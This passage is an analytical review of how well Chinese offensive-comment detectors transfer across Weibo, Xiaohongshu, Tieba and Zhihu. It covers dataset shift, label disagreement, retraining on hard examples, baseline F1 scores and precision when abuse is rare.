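The team then sampled 500 comments per platform. They crawled the Weibo and Xiaohongshu comments from trending topics, and took the Tieba and Zhihu comments from ToxiCN, favouring long, adversarial and veiled ones. Annotators marked each comment as normal, openly offensive or implicitly offensive. Implicit offence covers sarcasm, metaphor and sound-based innuendo without an openly abusive word. The detector has only two labels, so the team merged open and implicit offence when scoring it.

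| Test set | Openly offensive | Implicitly offensive | Offensive comments missed | Harmless comments flagged | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COLD | – | – | 245 of 2,107 | 731 of 3,216 | 0.792 |
| Weibo | 80 | 83 | 108 of 163 | 38 of 337 | 0.430 |
| Xiaohongshu | 24 | 144 | 144 of 168 | 30 of 332 | 0.216 |
| Tieba | 123 | 126 | 127 of 249 | 77 of 251 | 0.545 |
| Zhihu | 87 | 143 | 108 of 230 | 83 of 270 | 0.561 |

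On all four new sets the detector's F1 is lower than flagging every comment would have earned.

The team describe the 144 missed Xiaohongshu comments as implicit, but 144 is the number of all offensive comments the detector missed there. The set also happens to contain 144 implicit comments. Since the detector caught only 24 offensive comments, it must have missed at least 120 of the implicit ones. It flagged 14% of the offensive comments and 9% of the harmless ones, so it could barely tell them apart.

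Many of the offensive comments the detector missed contain no rude word. One Weibo user asks someone why, knowing they will die eventually, they don't carry a coffin around every day. The team also describes deleting everything except Chinese characters before the text reaches the model. If they did this to the test comments, the detector never saw the emoji, letters and digits that users put in place of insults.

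### Measuring the distance between collections

The team used two measures of how much each new set differs from COLD. One is Jaccard overlap, the number of distinct words that occur in both collections divided by the number that occur in either. Two collections with 1,000 distinct words each, 400 of them in common, have an overlap of 400 / 1,600, or 0.25. A higher figure means more similar vocabulary.

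To calculate the other measure, the Proxy-A distance, researchers train a classifier to tell which of two collections a comment came from. The usual formula is 2 × (1 − 2 × error rate), which gives 0 if the classifier does no better than guessing and 2 if it is always right.

| Collection | Vocabulary overlap with COLD | Proxy-A distance from COLD |
|---|---|---|
| Zhihu | 0.385 | 0.96 |
| Tieba | 0.344 | 1.32 |
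| Weibo | 0.209 | 1.67 |
| Xiaohongshu | 0.173 | 1.69 |

By that formula, a classifier could tell the new Weibo comments from those in COLD about 92% of the time, although COLD also contains Weibo comments. The Tieba comments are more similar to COLD, even though COLD does not cover Tieba. The team suggest that the Weibo gap comes from differences in collection time, topics and text cleaning.

They also conclude that Xiaohongshu is the farthest from the other platforms and that Tieba and Zhihu are the most alike. Their Proxy-A distances contradict this. The closest pair is Weibo and Xiaohongshu, at 0.453, so the classifier identified the right platform only about 61% of the time. The distances seem to depend more on who collected the comments, when and how, than on which site they came from.

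The detector's F1 is lower on platforms farther from COLD, but distance doesn't fully explain the differences. Weibo and Xiaohongshu are almost equally far from COLD, yet F1 on Weibo is twice as high. One likely reason is that 86% of the offensive Xiaohongshu comments are implicit, compared with 51% on Weibo. A classifier can also separate two collections by features that hardly matter for detecting insults, such as comment length.

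### Disputed labels

Two annotators labelled the comments independently, and a third settled disagreements. Kappa was 0.55, compared with 0.819 for COLD's test set. The first two annotators agreed on 77.5% of comments overall, 92.5% on Zhihu and only 62.5% on Tieba.

These percentages cannot be based on all 500 comments from each platform, because 92.5% of 500 is 462.5. The team must have measured agreement on a subset, possibly as few as 40 comments per platform. If so, the gap between Zhihu and Tieba would be real, but its size would be very uncertain.

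The team also audited 192 of the cases where the detector and the label disagreed. They found the detector wrong in 114 (59%) and the label wrong in 35 (18%), and judged the other 43 (22%) borderline. They take this as evidence that the labels are good. A separate check of 106 comments found clear errors in only about 3%.

But the detector and the labels disagreed on 715 of the 2,000 comments. If the audited cases are typical, about 130 of those labels are wrong. Correcting them would raise the detector's accuracy across the four sets from 64% to about 71%, compared with 82% on COLD. Labelling mistakes therefore explain part of the drop, but most of it must have another cause.

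### Platform, time, topic or labelling standard

Platforms differ in tone, and Ren and colleagues argue in their review that the same sentence can express different intentions on Weibo, Douyin and Zhihu. The fairest comparisons are between sites whose comments the same people gathered in the same way. Lu and colleagues collected comments from Tieba and Zhihu for ToxiCN, and the detector's F1 is nearly the same on both. Its F1 differs by 21 points between Weibo and Xiaohongshu, the two sites with trending topics, so Xiaohongshu's veiled style may well make offensive comments there harder to detect. Platform cannot explain why the detector scores so much lower on Weibo than on COLD, because Weibo is one of COLD's own sources.

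The experiment cannot show whether date or topic matters more, because the new Weibo and Xiaohongshu comments differ from COLD in both. The comments in COLD and ToxiCN date from 2022 or earlier and mostly concern a few social groups, while the new ones come from whatever was trending. The team do not give the date of the crawl, but one of their examples mentions Doubao, the chatbot that ByteDance launched in 2023, so at least some of the comments date from then or later.

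Evidence on slang suggests that detectors do age. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *New Terms, New Toxicity*, compiled 974 harmless-looking terms with a hostile or illicit meaning, such as 安卓 ("Android") for people the speaker considers low-class. They then tested detectors on 490 harmful sentences containing such terms:

- Five commercial moderation services caught between 0% and 26% of the sentences.
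- GPT-4o, from 2024, caught 56%.
- Gemini 3 Flash, from late 2025, caught 92%.

On ordinary sentences without such slang, GPT-4o and Gemini were both correct about 92% or 93% of the time, so the newer model's advantage is specific to the slang. The moderation services' figures are harder to interpret because Baidu's service, which caught none of the slang, flagged none of the ordinary harmful sentences either. Some of the terms are not very new. A language model probably wrote the test sentences, which may make the hostile meaning plainer than in real comments.

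Slang newer than a model's training data can cause errors. The term 春山学 ("spring mountain philosophy"), which mocks people who scheme at the group's expense, arose from a television gala in February 2024. Qwen2.5-7B, whose training data ends in October 2023, gave the term a made-up meaning and misclassified a sentence containing it.

Cui and colleagues trained this model to look up unfamiliar terms with a search engine, which raised its detection rate from 62% to 93%. The same training without the search tool raised the rate to 88%, but the model often gave a wrong explanation for a correct label. For example, it explained 深井冰 ("ice deep underground"), which sounds like 神经病 ("mentally ill"), as an insult for someone emotionally cold.

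*Hatevolution* (Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on English Reddit posts from 2017 to 2022. Most were worse at finding hateful posts from the later years, and GPT-4o's F1 for hateful posts fell from 0.76 to 0.60. This is weaker evidence of a steady decline than it appears.

One small model in the study labelled every post harmless, and its scores imply that the share of hateful posts fell from about 50% to 29% over the period. That change alone would lower GPT-4o's F1 to about 0.64, even if its error rates stayed the same. Most of the decline in its F1 therefore probably reflects the mix of posts. Another test in the study avoids this problem by replacing one word in a sentence with a newly coined word that has the same meaning. Six of the 20 models changed their answer more than 10% of the time.

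A difference in labelling standards is the best-supported explanation for the detector's drop in performance on Tieba and Zhihu, where the comments are close to COLD's in date and topic. ToxiCN's definition of toxicity, for example, is broader than COLD's definition of offence. Ren, Zhao and Wang also relabelled the comments with their own three labels, which introduced another standard, and their preference for veiled texts made the sets harder to classify.

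Older Chinese tests also support this explanation. Deng and colleagues trained a BERT-type model on COLD and tested it on CDial-Bias, from Zhihu, and SWSR, from Weibo, which both overlap with COLD's topics. Macro F1 fell from 0.814 on COLD to 0.691 on CDial-Bias and 0.689 on SWSR. A similar model trained on only 1,000 SWSR comments scored 0.740 on SWSR. Those comments were labelled by SWSR's own standard, which may explain the higher score, but they also matched the test set's subject, sexism.

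According to *xList-Hate* (2026), earlier researchers attributed hate speech detectors' poor transfer between datasets partly to labels based on different definitions and partly to detectors learning the quirks of one dataset.

Ren, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tried to measure the effect in *The Cross-Domain Generalization Cost of Offensive Language Detection*. They trained a multilingual BERT model on OLID, an English dataset, and tested it on MLMA, which covers English, French and Arabic. Macro F1 fell from 0.795 to 0.431 on MLMA's English comments, and by a further 0.065 for French and 0.177 for Arabic. They attribute the English loss mainly to annotation standards.

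That loss has several causes, however. About two thirds of OLID's comments are inoffensive, compared with 12% of MLMA's English comments. The team also created some of the difference in standards by counting every MLMA comment with any label other than "normal" as offensive, including those labelled "fearful".

A cleaner test for Chinese would use new Weibo comments, collected with COLD's old keywords and labelled under COLD's guidelines. The platform, topic and labelling standard would then stay the same, so any drop in the detector's performance would be due mainly to time.

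### Repair with hard examples

Ren, Zhao and Wang tried to improve their detector by training it further on its own mistakes. They ran it on the remaining comments from each platform and looked for two kinds of error. In the first, the detector was at least 85% confident, and most of these were sarcastic comments that it labelled harmless. In the second, its confidence was between 50% and 60%, often because of unfamiliar slang. They chose 100 errors per platform, used 320 of the 400 for training and kept 80 to check progress.

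| Platform | Extra offensive comments caught | Extra false alarms | F1 before | F1 after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weibo | 45 | 73 | 0.430 | 0.535 | 0.708 | 0.652 |
| Xiaohongshu | 59 | 70 | 0.216 | 0.473 | 0.652 | 0.630 |
| Tieba | 60 | 29 | 0.545 | 0.678 | 0.592 | 0.654 |
| Zhihu | 35 | 5 | 0.561 | 0.661 | 0.618 | 0.678 |

F1 rose on all four platforms, but on Weibo and Xiaohongshu the repair added more false alarms than correct detections, so accuracy fell. Some of the F1 gain on Xiaohongshu still reflects a better ability to tell offensive comments from harmless ones. The repaired detector flags 49% of the offensive comments and 30% of the harmless ones, a much wider gap than the original 14% and 9%. F1 rose least on Zhihu, the platform closest to COLD, but there the repaired detector caught 35 more offensive comments with only 5 more false alarms.

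The table probably shows a lucky run, because its four F1 scores average 0.587 after the repair, while the mean over five runs was 0.540, with a standard deviation of 0.017. Before the repair, the average was 0.438.

The team also trained the detector on 320 randomly chosen comments, and the average fell to 0.372. They conclude that the difficulty of the examples matters more than their number. But the hard set contained 142 offensive comments and the random set only 93, which could have made the detector trained on the hard set more likely to flag comments. When each set was cut to 93 offensive and 178 harmless comments, the average was 0.478 with the hard examples and 0.413 with the random ones. The hard examples still did better, but their gain over the unrepaired detector shrank from 0.102 to 0.040.

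The method also requires more than 400 labels, because someone has to judge a comment to know whether the detector got it wrong. The team therefore needed labels for many comments that they then discarded, and they do not report how many.

They also did not retest the repaired detector on COLD, although they had aimed to preserve its performance there. The English experiment by Ren and colleagues suggests that such a retest matters. Training on 500 of MLMA's English comments raised macro F1 on that set from 0.431 to 0.510, but lowered it on OLID from 0.795 to an average of 0.435. The size of the drop varied widely, with the three runs scoring 0.371, 0.686 and 0.248 on OLID.

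When they instead trained on thousands of MLMA comments in all three languages and mixed in 30 OLID comments for every 100 new ones, the OLID score fell only to 0.754, and the MLMA English score rose to 0.538. Ren, Zhao and Wang do not describe any such mixing for their Chinese detector, whose 320 repair examples came only from the new platforms and ToxiCN.

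## How balance, negatives and labels shape a score

The repaired detector's F1 rose partly because it flagged more comments. Flagging more comments tends to raise F1 when a third or half of the test set is offensive, and to lower it when offensive comments are rare. The Chinese datasets differ widely in their share of offensive comments, in what their inoffensive comments look like, and in who labelled the comments.

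| Dataset | Source and selection | Size | Offensive share | Inoffensive items | Labellers | Agreement (kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COLD test set | Weibo and Zhihu, by keyword and sub-topic | 5,323 | 40% | Comments on the same topics, 668 of them anti-bias | Three people per comment | 0.819 |
| ToxiCN | Zhihu and Tieba, by keyword | 12,011 | 54% | Comments on the same topics | Word list, then three or more people | 0.62 |
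| STATE ToxiCN | Part of ToxiCN | 8,029 | 62% | Include personal insults | Two or more people, then experts | 0.68 |
| ToxiCloakCN | ToxiCN comments, altered | 4,582 per version | 50% | Also altered, with insult words where possible | ToxiCN's labels | – |
| HED-COLD | COLD comments, altered | 10,000 | 51% | Also altered | COLD's labels | – |
| CNTP | ToxiCN comments, altered | 20,087 | 100% | 2,696 unaltered comments kept separately | ToxiCN's labels | – |
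| PCR-ToxiCN | RedNote, by hand | 500 | 50% | Puns and typing errors | Three people per comment | 0.815 |
| ChineseHarm-Bench | One platform's violation records | 6,000 | 17% abuse | Other violations and AI-written answers | The platform, then one person | – |
| SCCD | Whole Weibo threads | 38,999 | 25% | The rest of each thread | A language model, with people checking | 9% of sessions failed a final check |
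| CHNCI | Trending events on four platforms | 415,463 | 19% | Other comments on the same events | People who read a model's explanations | 0.609 |
| Four-platform test | Trending topics and ToxiCN | 2,000 | 41% | Comments from the same sources | Two people and an arbiter | 0.55 |

Each share follows the team's own definition, so STATE ToxiCN's 62% refers to hateful posts and SCCD's 25% to bullying comments. None of the teams took a random sample of all posts on a platform, so the shares reflect how the teams searched and selected, and are weak evidence of how common abuse is.

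### The score for flagging everything

A detector that flags every comment has a recall of 1 and a precision equal to p, the share of comments that are offensive. Its F1 is therefore 2p / (1 + p). On a balanced set, where p is 0.5, that is 0.667, which any useful detector should beat comfortably.

| Test set | Offensive share | F1 for flagging everything | F1 of a detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCR-ToxiCN | 50.0% | 0.667 | 0.676 (Qwen2.5-72B) |
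| Tieba | 49.8% | 0.665 | 0.678 (repaired detector) |
| Zhihu | 46.0% | 0.630 | 0.661 (repaired detector) |
| COLD | 39.6% | 0.567 | 0.78 (COLDetector) |
| Xiaohongshu | 33.6% | 0.503 | 0.473 (repaired detector) |
| Weibo | 32.6% | 0.492 | 0.535 (repaired detector) |

The repaired detector's 0.535 on Weibo beats the score for flagging everything by a wider margin than Qwen2.5-72B's 0.676 on the RedNote comments, although it is a much lower score. On Xiaohongshu, the repair more than doubled the detector's F1 but left it below the score for flagging everything. Only COLDetector beats that score by a large margin, and it was trained on comments that the same team had collected and labelled.

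A detector that scores below 2p / (1 + p), the F1 for flagging everything, can still be useful. F1 doesn't count harmless comments that are correctly left unflagged, so on a balanced set it undervalues cautious detectors. GPT-4o's F1 of 0.597 on PCR-ToxiCN is below that threshold, but a moderator would still choose GPT-4o over flagging everything because it wrongly flagged only 6 of the 250 harmless comments.

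### Precision when abuse is rare

Recall depends only on the offensive comments, and the false-alarm rate, the share of harmless comments that a detector flags, depends only on the harmless ones. If both rates stay fixed, it is possible to calculate precision for any prevalence, which is the share of offensive comments in the stream a detector faces. With recall r, false-alarm rate f and prevalence p, the detector correctly flags a fraction rp of all comments and wrongly flags f(1 − p), so

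precision = rp / (rp + f(1 − p)).

F1 is then 2rp / (p(1 + r) + f(1 − p)). The table applies both formulas to the counts that Guo and colleagues published for PCR-ToxiCN.

| Detector | Recall | False-alarm rate | Precision at 50% / 10% / 1% | F1 at 50% / 10% / 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.436 | 0.024 | 0.948 / 0.669 / 0.155 | 0.597 / 0.528 / 0.229 |
| o3-mini | 0.544 | 0.076 | 0.877 / 0.443 / 0.067 | 0.672 / 0.488 / 0.120 |
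| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.588 | 0.152 | 0.795 / 0.301 / 0.038 | 0.676 / 0.398 / 0.071 |
| Flagging everything | 1 | 1 | 0.500 / 0.100 / 0.010 | 0.667 / 0.182 / 0.020 |

Among 10,000 comments of which 100 are offensive, GPT-4o would catch about 44 of the offensive ones and wrongly flag about 238 of the 9,900 harmless ones. Roughly one in six flagged comments would be offensive, compared with 19 in 20 on the benchmark.

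The models' ranking also changes. Qwen2.5-72B has the highest F1 on the balanced set, but when only 10% of comments are offensive, it falls to fifth of the seven models and GPT-4o rises from sixth to first. GPT-4o overtakes o3-mini once fewer than about 16% of comments are offensive. So a developer who chooses a model by its published F1 could pick one of the weaker ones for a platform where abuse is uncommon.

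These figures describe a hypothetical stream in which every comment contains a sound-based substitution, as every comment in PCR-ToxiCN does. GPT-4o might raise fewer false alarms on ordinary comments. If it wrongly flagged 0.1% of non-toxic comments, precision at 1% prevalence would be 0.81 instead of 0.155. Recall would probably be higher too, since GPT-4o caught 81% of the undisguised toxic comments in *Exploring Multimodal Challenges in Toxic Chinese Detection*.

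### How common abuse is

The most direct measurements of how common hate speech is come from Twitter. *HateDay* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024) took random samples from all the tweets posted on 21 September 2022, in eight languages and four English-speaking countries, and had three people label each of the 240,000 tweets. Hate speech averaged 0.7% of tweets and stayed below 2% in every sample. Offensive tweets that attacked no group were more common than hate speech in every sample, from 2.5 times as common in French to 19 times in Portuguese.

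An overlapping team, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026), later applied Twitter's own rules on hateful conduct to 540,000 tweets from the same day and put hate at 0.29% in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*. The definition probably explains part of the difference. *HateDay* counted attacks on political groups, which made up as much as 66% of the hate in its German sample, while Twitter's policy did not list political views as a protected trait.

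Neither study covers Chinese. *Measuring the Prevalence of Anti-Social Behavior in Online Communities* (2022), which covers a wider range of abuse, estimated that 6.25% of unmoderated Reddit comments in 2016 and 4.28% in 2020 broke norms shared by most communities on the site.

The Chinese figures come from narrower collections:

- *Persuasion or Insulting?* (2024) found uncivil language in 55.53% of the posts in a debate about gender. About 16% of all posts were both uncivil and constructive. This is the rate for one heated argument.
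- Bullying comments made up 8.9% of the comments on CHNCI's incidents without bullying, and 2.8% of those in SCCD's sessions without bullying.
- Yang and Lin's keyword search of Taiwanese sentences implies a profanity rate of about 2.4%, not counting swearwords missing from their list.

Ren and colleagues rank Chinese platforms by severity but give no percentages. A range of 1% to 10% for offensive comments on a mainland platform seems reasonable, but it is a guess based on data from other places that use other definitions. GPT-4o's calculated precision rises from 0.155 at 1% to 0.669 at 10%.

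*HateDay* also tested detectors on a random sample of tweets. It measured average precision, which summarises precision over all levels of recall. The mean score was 87.2% on HateCheck (sentences that researchers wrote to test specific difficulties), 40% on existing academic datasets and only 9.4% on the random tweets. Tonneau and colleagues conclude that academic datasets greatly overestimate how well detectors work in practice.

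Some of that fall comes from the lower prevalence of hate alone. A detector that scored tweets at random would have an average precision equal to the prevalence, and a detector whose recall and false-alarm rates stay the same also scores lower where hate is rarer. The mixture of non-hateful tweets also matters. Among the 50 highest-scoring tweets in each sample, an average of 32.3% were offensive but not hateful.

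In the later audit, the large language model GPT-5.1 reached high recall only with very low precision. Older detectors could still rank tweets usefully. About half of the hateful tweets fell within the top 3.2% by score, so moderators who read only those would find one hateful tweet in roughly every 22, compared with one in 345 if they read at random. A single F1 score doesn't measure how well a detector ranks tweets, because it is calculated at one fixed threshold.

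### Which harmless comments

The kind of harmless comments in a test set can matter as much as how many there are. COLDetector wrongly flagged 62% of the anti-bias comments in COLD's test set and 11% of the other inoffensive ones. Anti-bias comments make up 21% of the inoffensive items, so the overall false-alarm rate is 21%. On a platform where such comments were rare, the rate would be close to 11%.

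That is still too high for a stream with little abuse. At a recall of 0.85 and a false-alarm rate of 21%, COLDetector's precision would fall from 0.72 on the test set to 0.31 if 10% of comments were offensive, and to 0.04 if 1% were. With a false-alarm rate of 11%, precision in the 1% case would be only 0.07. These calculations assume that ordinary comments are as hard to judge as remarks about race, gender and region, but most are probably easier.

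The harmless comments in CNTP are undisguised, so they are little help in estimating how often a model would flag harmless wordplay. ToxiCloakCN includes altered harmless comments, but its program produces spellings that few people would choose. PCR-ToxiCN has only 250 harmless comments, though their altered spellings were chosen by people.

To predict precision on a platform, a developer needs enough offensive comments to measure recall and a separate, large random sample of ordinary comments to measure false alarms. None of the datasets compared here provides that random sample.

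### What a small test can show

With 250 offensive comments, o3-mini's recall of 54.4% has a standard error of √(0.544 × 0.456 / 250), or 3.2 percentage points. The usual 95% margin is about twice that, so a similar sample could easily have given a recall anywhere from 48% to 61%. The three best F1 scores on PCR-ToxiCN (0.676, 0.672 and 0.670) are effectively tied. The 11-point gap in recall between o3-mini and GPT-4o is larger than chance would normally produce.

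The margin of error on recall is wide for the digit substitutions because only 13 of these comments are offensive, so each one changes recall by nearly 8 points. A model that caught 10 of them would have a recall of 77%, with a plausible range from about 50% to 92%. COLD's test set has 2,107 offensive comments, so the margin on COLDetector's recall is about 1.5 points.

Rare errors are harder to measure precisely. GPT-4o's 6 false alarms in 250 are consistent with a true rate between about 1.1% and 5.1%. At a prevalence of 10%, its precision could therefore be anywhere from 0.49 to 0.81, even if its recall estimate is exactly right. A model that flagged none of the 250 could still have a true false-alarm rate of about 1.2%. At that rate, with GPT-4o's recall and a prevalence of 1%, nearly three quarters of its flags would be wrong.

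A random sample can contain too few hateful posts to estimate recall well. For *HateDay*, people labeled 20,000 tweets from Kenya and found only 31 hateful ones.

Sampling error accounts only for chance in which comments are drawn, not for comments that a search never finds, such as the puns that the RedNote collectors did not recognise.

### The same comment under two guidelines

COLD classes comments that describe prejudice without sharing it as "anti-bias", which counts as inoffensive, while ToxiCN classes them as "reporting", which counts as toxic. One anti-bias example in COLD's guide says that people in Guangdong did discriminate against outsiders in the early 2000s, but that relations have since improved.

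The Guangdong comment would be toxic by the wording of ToxiCN's guide, but the guide is not very consistent on this point. Lu and colleagues list four signs of hate speech: attacking a group, inciting hatred, spreading prejudice through stereotypes or distorted facts, and ridiculing a group through sarcasm or humour. A comment that merely condemns discrimination shows none of them.

A detector that applied COLD's rules perfectly to ToxiCN, and so let all 913 reporting comments pass, would have a precision of 1, a recall of 0.86 and an F1 of 0.92. If it also passed all 816 comments in the general offensive class, its F1 would fall to 0.85. The true F1 lies between 0.85 and 0.92, because COLD would count the personal insults in that class as offensive. COLD might also count some reporting comments as offensive, such as the one in which a friend says that Henan people steal manhole covers.

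A detector that applied ToxiCN's rules perfectly to COLD's test set could flag as many as 668 anti-bias comments, which would give it a precision of 0.76 and an F1 of 0.86. These are the lowest scores to expect, because some of the comments simply praise the people of a province and would not meet ToxiCN's definition of reporting.

COLDetector lost most of its precision by flagging anti-bias comments, but on ToxiCN, flagging many similar comments would count as correct. Training it to let such comments pass would therefore raise its precision on COLD and lower its recall on ToxiCN, without changing how well it understands Chinese. Tonneau and colleagues' scoring is closer to COLD's on this point. In both Twitter studies, flagging a tweet that only quoted or mentioned hate counted as a false alarm.

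Disputed labels also limit how high a score can meaningfully go. Suppose two annotators each call a share p of comments offensive and agree with a kappa of κ. If one annotator's labels served as the answer key, the other's F1 would be p + κ(1 − p). That gives:

- 0.89 on COLD's test set
- 0.82 on ToxiCN
- 0.68 on CHNCI

ToxiCN and CHNCI have nearly the same annotator agreement (kappa of 0.62 and 0.609), but bullying comments are much rarer in CHNCI than toxic comments are in ToxiCN, so a similar level of disagreement affects a larger share of the bullying comments.

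Two annotators scored against each other would get a macro F1 of (1 + κ) / 2, or 0.81 on ToxiCN. RoBERTa scored 0.828 after training on the dataset. The labels come from a majority vote, which is steadier than one person's opinion, so a careful human could probably beat 0.81, and RoBERTa may still have room to improve. But a gain of a point or two on ToxiCN could easily come from learning its annotators' habits.

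### Are generated disguises easier?

Guo and colleagues argue that people's own disguises are harder to detect than generated ones. If so, the same model should do worse on PCR-ToxiCN than on generated homophones. Three models were tested on both PCR-ToxiCN and CNTP, so their recall on disguised offensive comments offers a rough check.

| Model | PCR-ToxiCN, Chinese instruction | CNTP homophones, Chinese instruction | CNTP homophones, English instruction |
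|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 43.6% | 49.0% | 20.9% |
| o3-mini | 54.4% | 48.6% | 43.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 42.0% | 53.5% | 37.3% |

With Chinese instructions, GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-7B caught more of the generated disguises, which fits the argument, but o3-mini caught fewer. Because PCR-ToxiCN has only 250 comments, sampling error could explain the differences for GPT-4o and o3-mini. Qwen2.5-7B's 11-point gap is clearly larger than sampling error.

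Translating the instruction changed GPT-4o's recall by 28 points, five times the gap between the two datasets. The two Chinese instructions also differ. Guo and colleagues warned only two of these three models, GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-7B, about homophones. The warning should have helped on the real comments, but both models still caught fewer of them, which slightly supports the argument.

The comparison with ToxiCloakCN depends on which version of its paper is used. GPT-4o's macro F1 of 0.683 on PCR-ToxiCN is below the 0.727 that Xiao and colleagues first reported for their homophone set, but above the 0.638 in their final version. Their instruction also leaves "offensive" undefined, so a model that used the everyday meaning would lose points on reporting comments even without any disguise.

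The underlying comments also differ. CNTP's come from arguments about race, gender, region and sexuality, while PCR-ToxiCN's include many short personal insults. A lower score on PCR-ToxiCN's real comments could come from cleverer disguises, milder insults or a different threshold for labeling a rude comment offensive.

The published scores give at most weak support to the claim that generated tests are easier. A fair comparison would start from the 250 offensive RedNote comments. Someone who understood them would rewrite each one in plain characters, and a program would then disguise the same words by matching toneless pinyin. Running the same model with the same instruction on all three versions would show how much people's disguises and the program's each lower the score.
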